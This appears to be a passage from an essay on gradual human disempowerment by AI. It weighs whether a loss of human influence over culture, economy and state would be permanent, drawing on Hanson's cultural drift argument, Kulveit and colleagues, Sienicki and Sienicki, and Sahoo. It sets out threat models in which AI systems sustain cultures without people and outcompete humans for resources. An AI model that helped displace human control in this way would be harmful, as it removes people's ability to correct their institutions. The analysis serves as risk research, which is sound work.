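A sufficiently harmful culture might eventually die out even if nobody noticed anything wrong. The economist Robin Hanson describes this kind of selection in *Our Big Oops*, a post about what he calls cultural drift. Three hundred years ago, he writes, there were hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures, and neighbours quickly replaced any that went badly wrong. Now, he argues, the world has something close to a single elite culture, which changes fast and faces little competition. War, famine and disease destroy far fewer cultures than they used to, so harmful norms can build up. His main example is low fertility.

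If current trends continue, Hanson expects the world's population and economy to peak and then decline, and innovation to stop. Small, insular religious groups with many children, such as the Amish, would then take over. A group that starts as one person in 10,000 and doubles every 20 years would make up half the population after about 266 years if everyone else's numbers stayed the same. He thinks the new majority would then become rich and peaceful, and start to drift too.

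On this account, a harmful culture is not permanent, though people may have to wait centuries for another to replace it. According to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, Hanson calls such a decline pretty bad but "not existential". The essay objects that if the Amish replaced liberal Western culture, selection would be working as intended, so the outcome looks like a failure only to members of the culture that lost. To test the permanence premise, we would also have to ask whether the people who took over could revise their culture. If an insular group had kept AI out and could still make its own decisions, humanity would have recovered its influence, even though most families alive today would not have recovered theirs.

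But Hanson's process depends on people to carry cultures. If AI systems could sustain a culture by themselves, it might survive the decline of the people who lived in it. A culture's dependence on people is the guardrail that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove. Hanson says that human-level AI would add to the selection pressure on cultures only if it were free to develop its own cultures independently of human ones. That would bring back competition, but the competition might favor whatever suits AI systems. The Amish would also need to keep their farmland for all 266 years, in an economy where AI systems might outbid them for it.

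Replacement is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI-made culture would be permanent, but it becomes a much weaker reason once the economy and the state no longer depend on people.

### AI as a means of recovery

AI could also make recovery easier. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that would faithfully represent a person's interests and keep up with competitors no human could match. They also mention tools for forecasting and collective bargaining. In Sahoo's proposed reforms, AI would process information for public forums and point out what a decision implied, while people still deliberated.

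Such help could restore several parts of revision capacity. An AI tutor could teach thousands of parents to tell stories without waiting for the few hundred remaining writers to train them. A bargaining system could reveal that seventy of a hundred families would switch if the others did, and set a date for them to switch together. This is a strong reply to the argument from decay, because that argument depends on rebuilding being hard, and AI might make it easy.

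A delegate has more difficulty with changed goals. Suppose it represents a father who grew up on AI stories and likes them. If it follows his present wishes, it will defend the culture that formed them. If it follows the wishes he would have had without AI, it has to guess what they are and overrule him, so he has no more influence than before. People also need some independent judgement to know whether their delegates still represent them. Even people who knew what they wanted might not get it. Guilbeault and colleagues expect the interplay between people and AI to produce cultural effects that nobody intended. They think this may severely limit attempts to steer culture through AI, though they don't conclude that it eliminates human agency.

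Kulveit and colleagues offer these ideas as directions for research, and say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. The help would also have to come from systems that people could control, or at least replace. If the only AI tutor in the storytelling country belonged to the company that supplied the stories, parents who wanted to stop relying on the company would need its help to do so.

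### Lost influence and lost means of return

In their October 2026 failure-mode analysis, Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a claim of permanent disempowerment needs separate evidence that people have lost influence and that there is no realistic way to restore it. Proof that people have handed over a great deal of authority does not show that they can't take it back.

They use one number for how much influence people have now, and another for the probability that people avoid losing it forever. One can be low while the other is high. Suppose people in one country have only a tenth of the influence they once had, but they have kept teachers, courts and rival suppliers, and have a 95% chance of avoiding permanent loss. People in another country still have 60% of their former influence, but these safeguards are disappearing and the chance is only 40%. An index of current influence would rank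 the first country as the one in greater danger, even though people in the second are much more likely to lose their influence permanently.

Sienicki and Sienicki add that neither a failure to recover by a particular date nor a low probability of recovery proves that a loss is permanent. Supporting the permanence premise requires explaining why each realistic route to recovery would stay closed. Decay mainly shows that people's influence could fall. The simultaneous failure of the economy, culture and the state would close some routes, and self-concealment would leave people with no reason to look for one.

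"Gradual Disempowerment" gives a fairly balanced answer to the objection that institutions will adapt. Aviation, medicine and nuclear energy all became better at managing their hazards, which gives some reason to expect institutions to adapt to AI. But they may not adapt in time, because institutions can improve and still fall behind if the systems they oversee improve faster.

The permanence premise doesn't have to be certain for the argument to matter. Suppose there is a 30% chance that people lose their revision capacity along with their influence over the economy and the state, and a 10% chance that such a loss would be permanent. The probability of permanent disempowerment is then 3%, and the probability of a temporary loss is 27%. Even 3% would be alarming, but with these figures a temporary loss is nine times as likely.

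### A loss that lasts for centuries

If people lost their influence over culture for 500 years and then regained it, the argument as written would fail. Premise 4 would be false, and the loss wouldn't be permanent disempowerment in Sienicki and Sienicki's sense, which excludes interruptions of limited length. Similarly, they say a civilization's collapse can last for centuries and still be recoverable.

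Kulveit and colleagues might still claim partial success, since "effectively irreversible" is a looser phrase than "permanent". None of the twenty or so generations who lived through those 500 years would be able to reverse the loss. That would justify much of the effort to prevent it. Whether the loss is comparable to extinction depends on whose lives count, as it does for any long but temporary loss.

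A long loss is also dangerous because it gives people more time to lose the ability to recover. If a temporary loss has a 0.1% chance of becoming permanent each year, the chance over 500 years is about 39%. People who can't revise their culture may also be unable to prevent other permanent harms in the meantime, such as a war that kills everyone. So a forecast that people would probably recover after several centuries shouldn't be very reassuring.

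### Relative disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues seem to judge relative disempowerment, a loss of influence only compared with AI, more harshly in the economy than in culture. They don't consider it obviously bad in culture, but they call it an enormous loss of human potential in the economy, even if nobody's quality of life falls, because people could no longer direct most resources towards ends they had chosen.

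A fall in the human share of culture is not a catastrophe in itself, because it can happen without anyone losing revision capacity. Suppose people write a million stories a year and AI systems write nine million. If AI output then grows to 999 million, the human share falls from 10% to 0.1%, although people write as much as before and parents can still fill every evening with human stories. The same share would be much more serious if children spent their days in the AI-made culture and their parents couldn't change it or keep them out of it.

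Relative disempowerment would prove the argument right only if it also left people permanently unable to revise the culture they lived in. This could happen in a rich and pleasant society, so the argument doesn't require absolute disempowerment.

In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo accepts that a community might choose, through a legitimate process, to give AI a large role in its culture, even though this would lower its score on his index. He thinks governments should respect that choice but keep the means to change course later. In the storytelling country, this could mean letting parents keep the AI stories they voted for while still paying some people to tell stories to any child who wants to listen.
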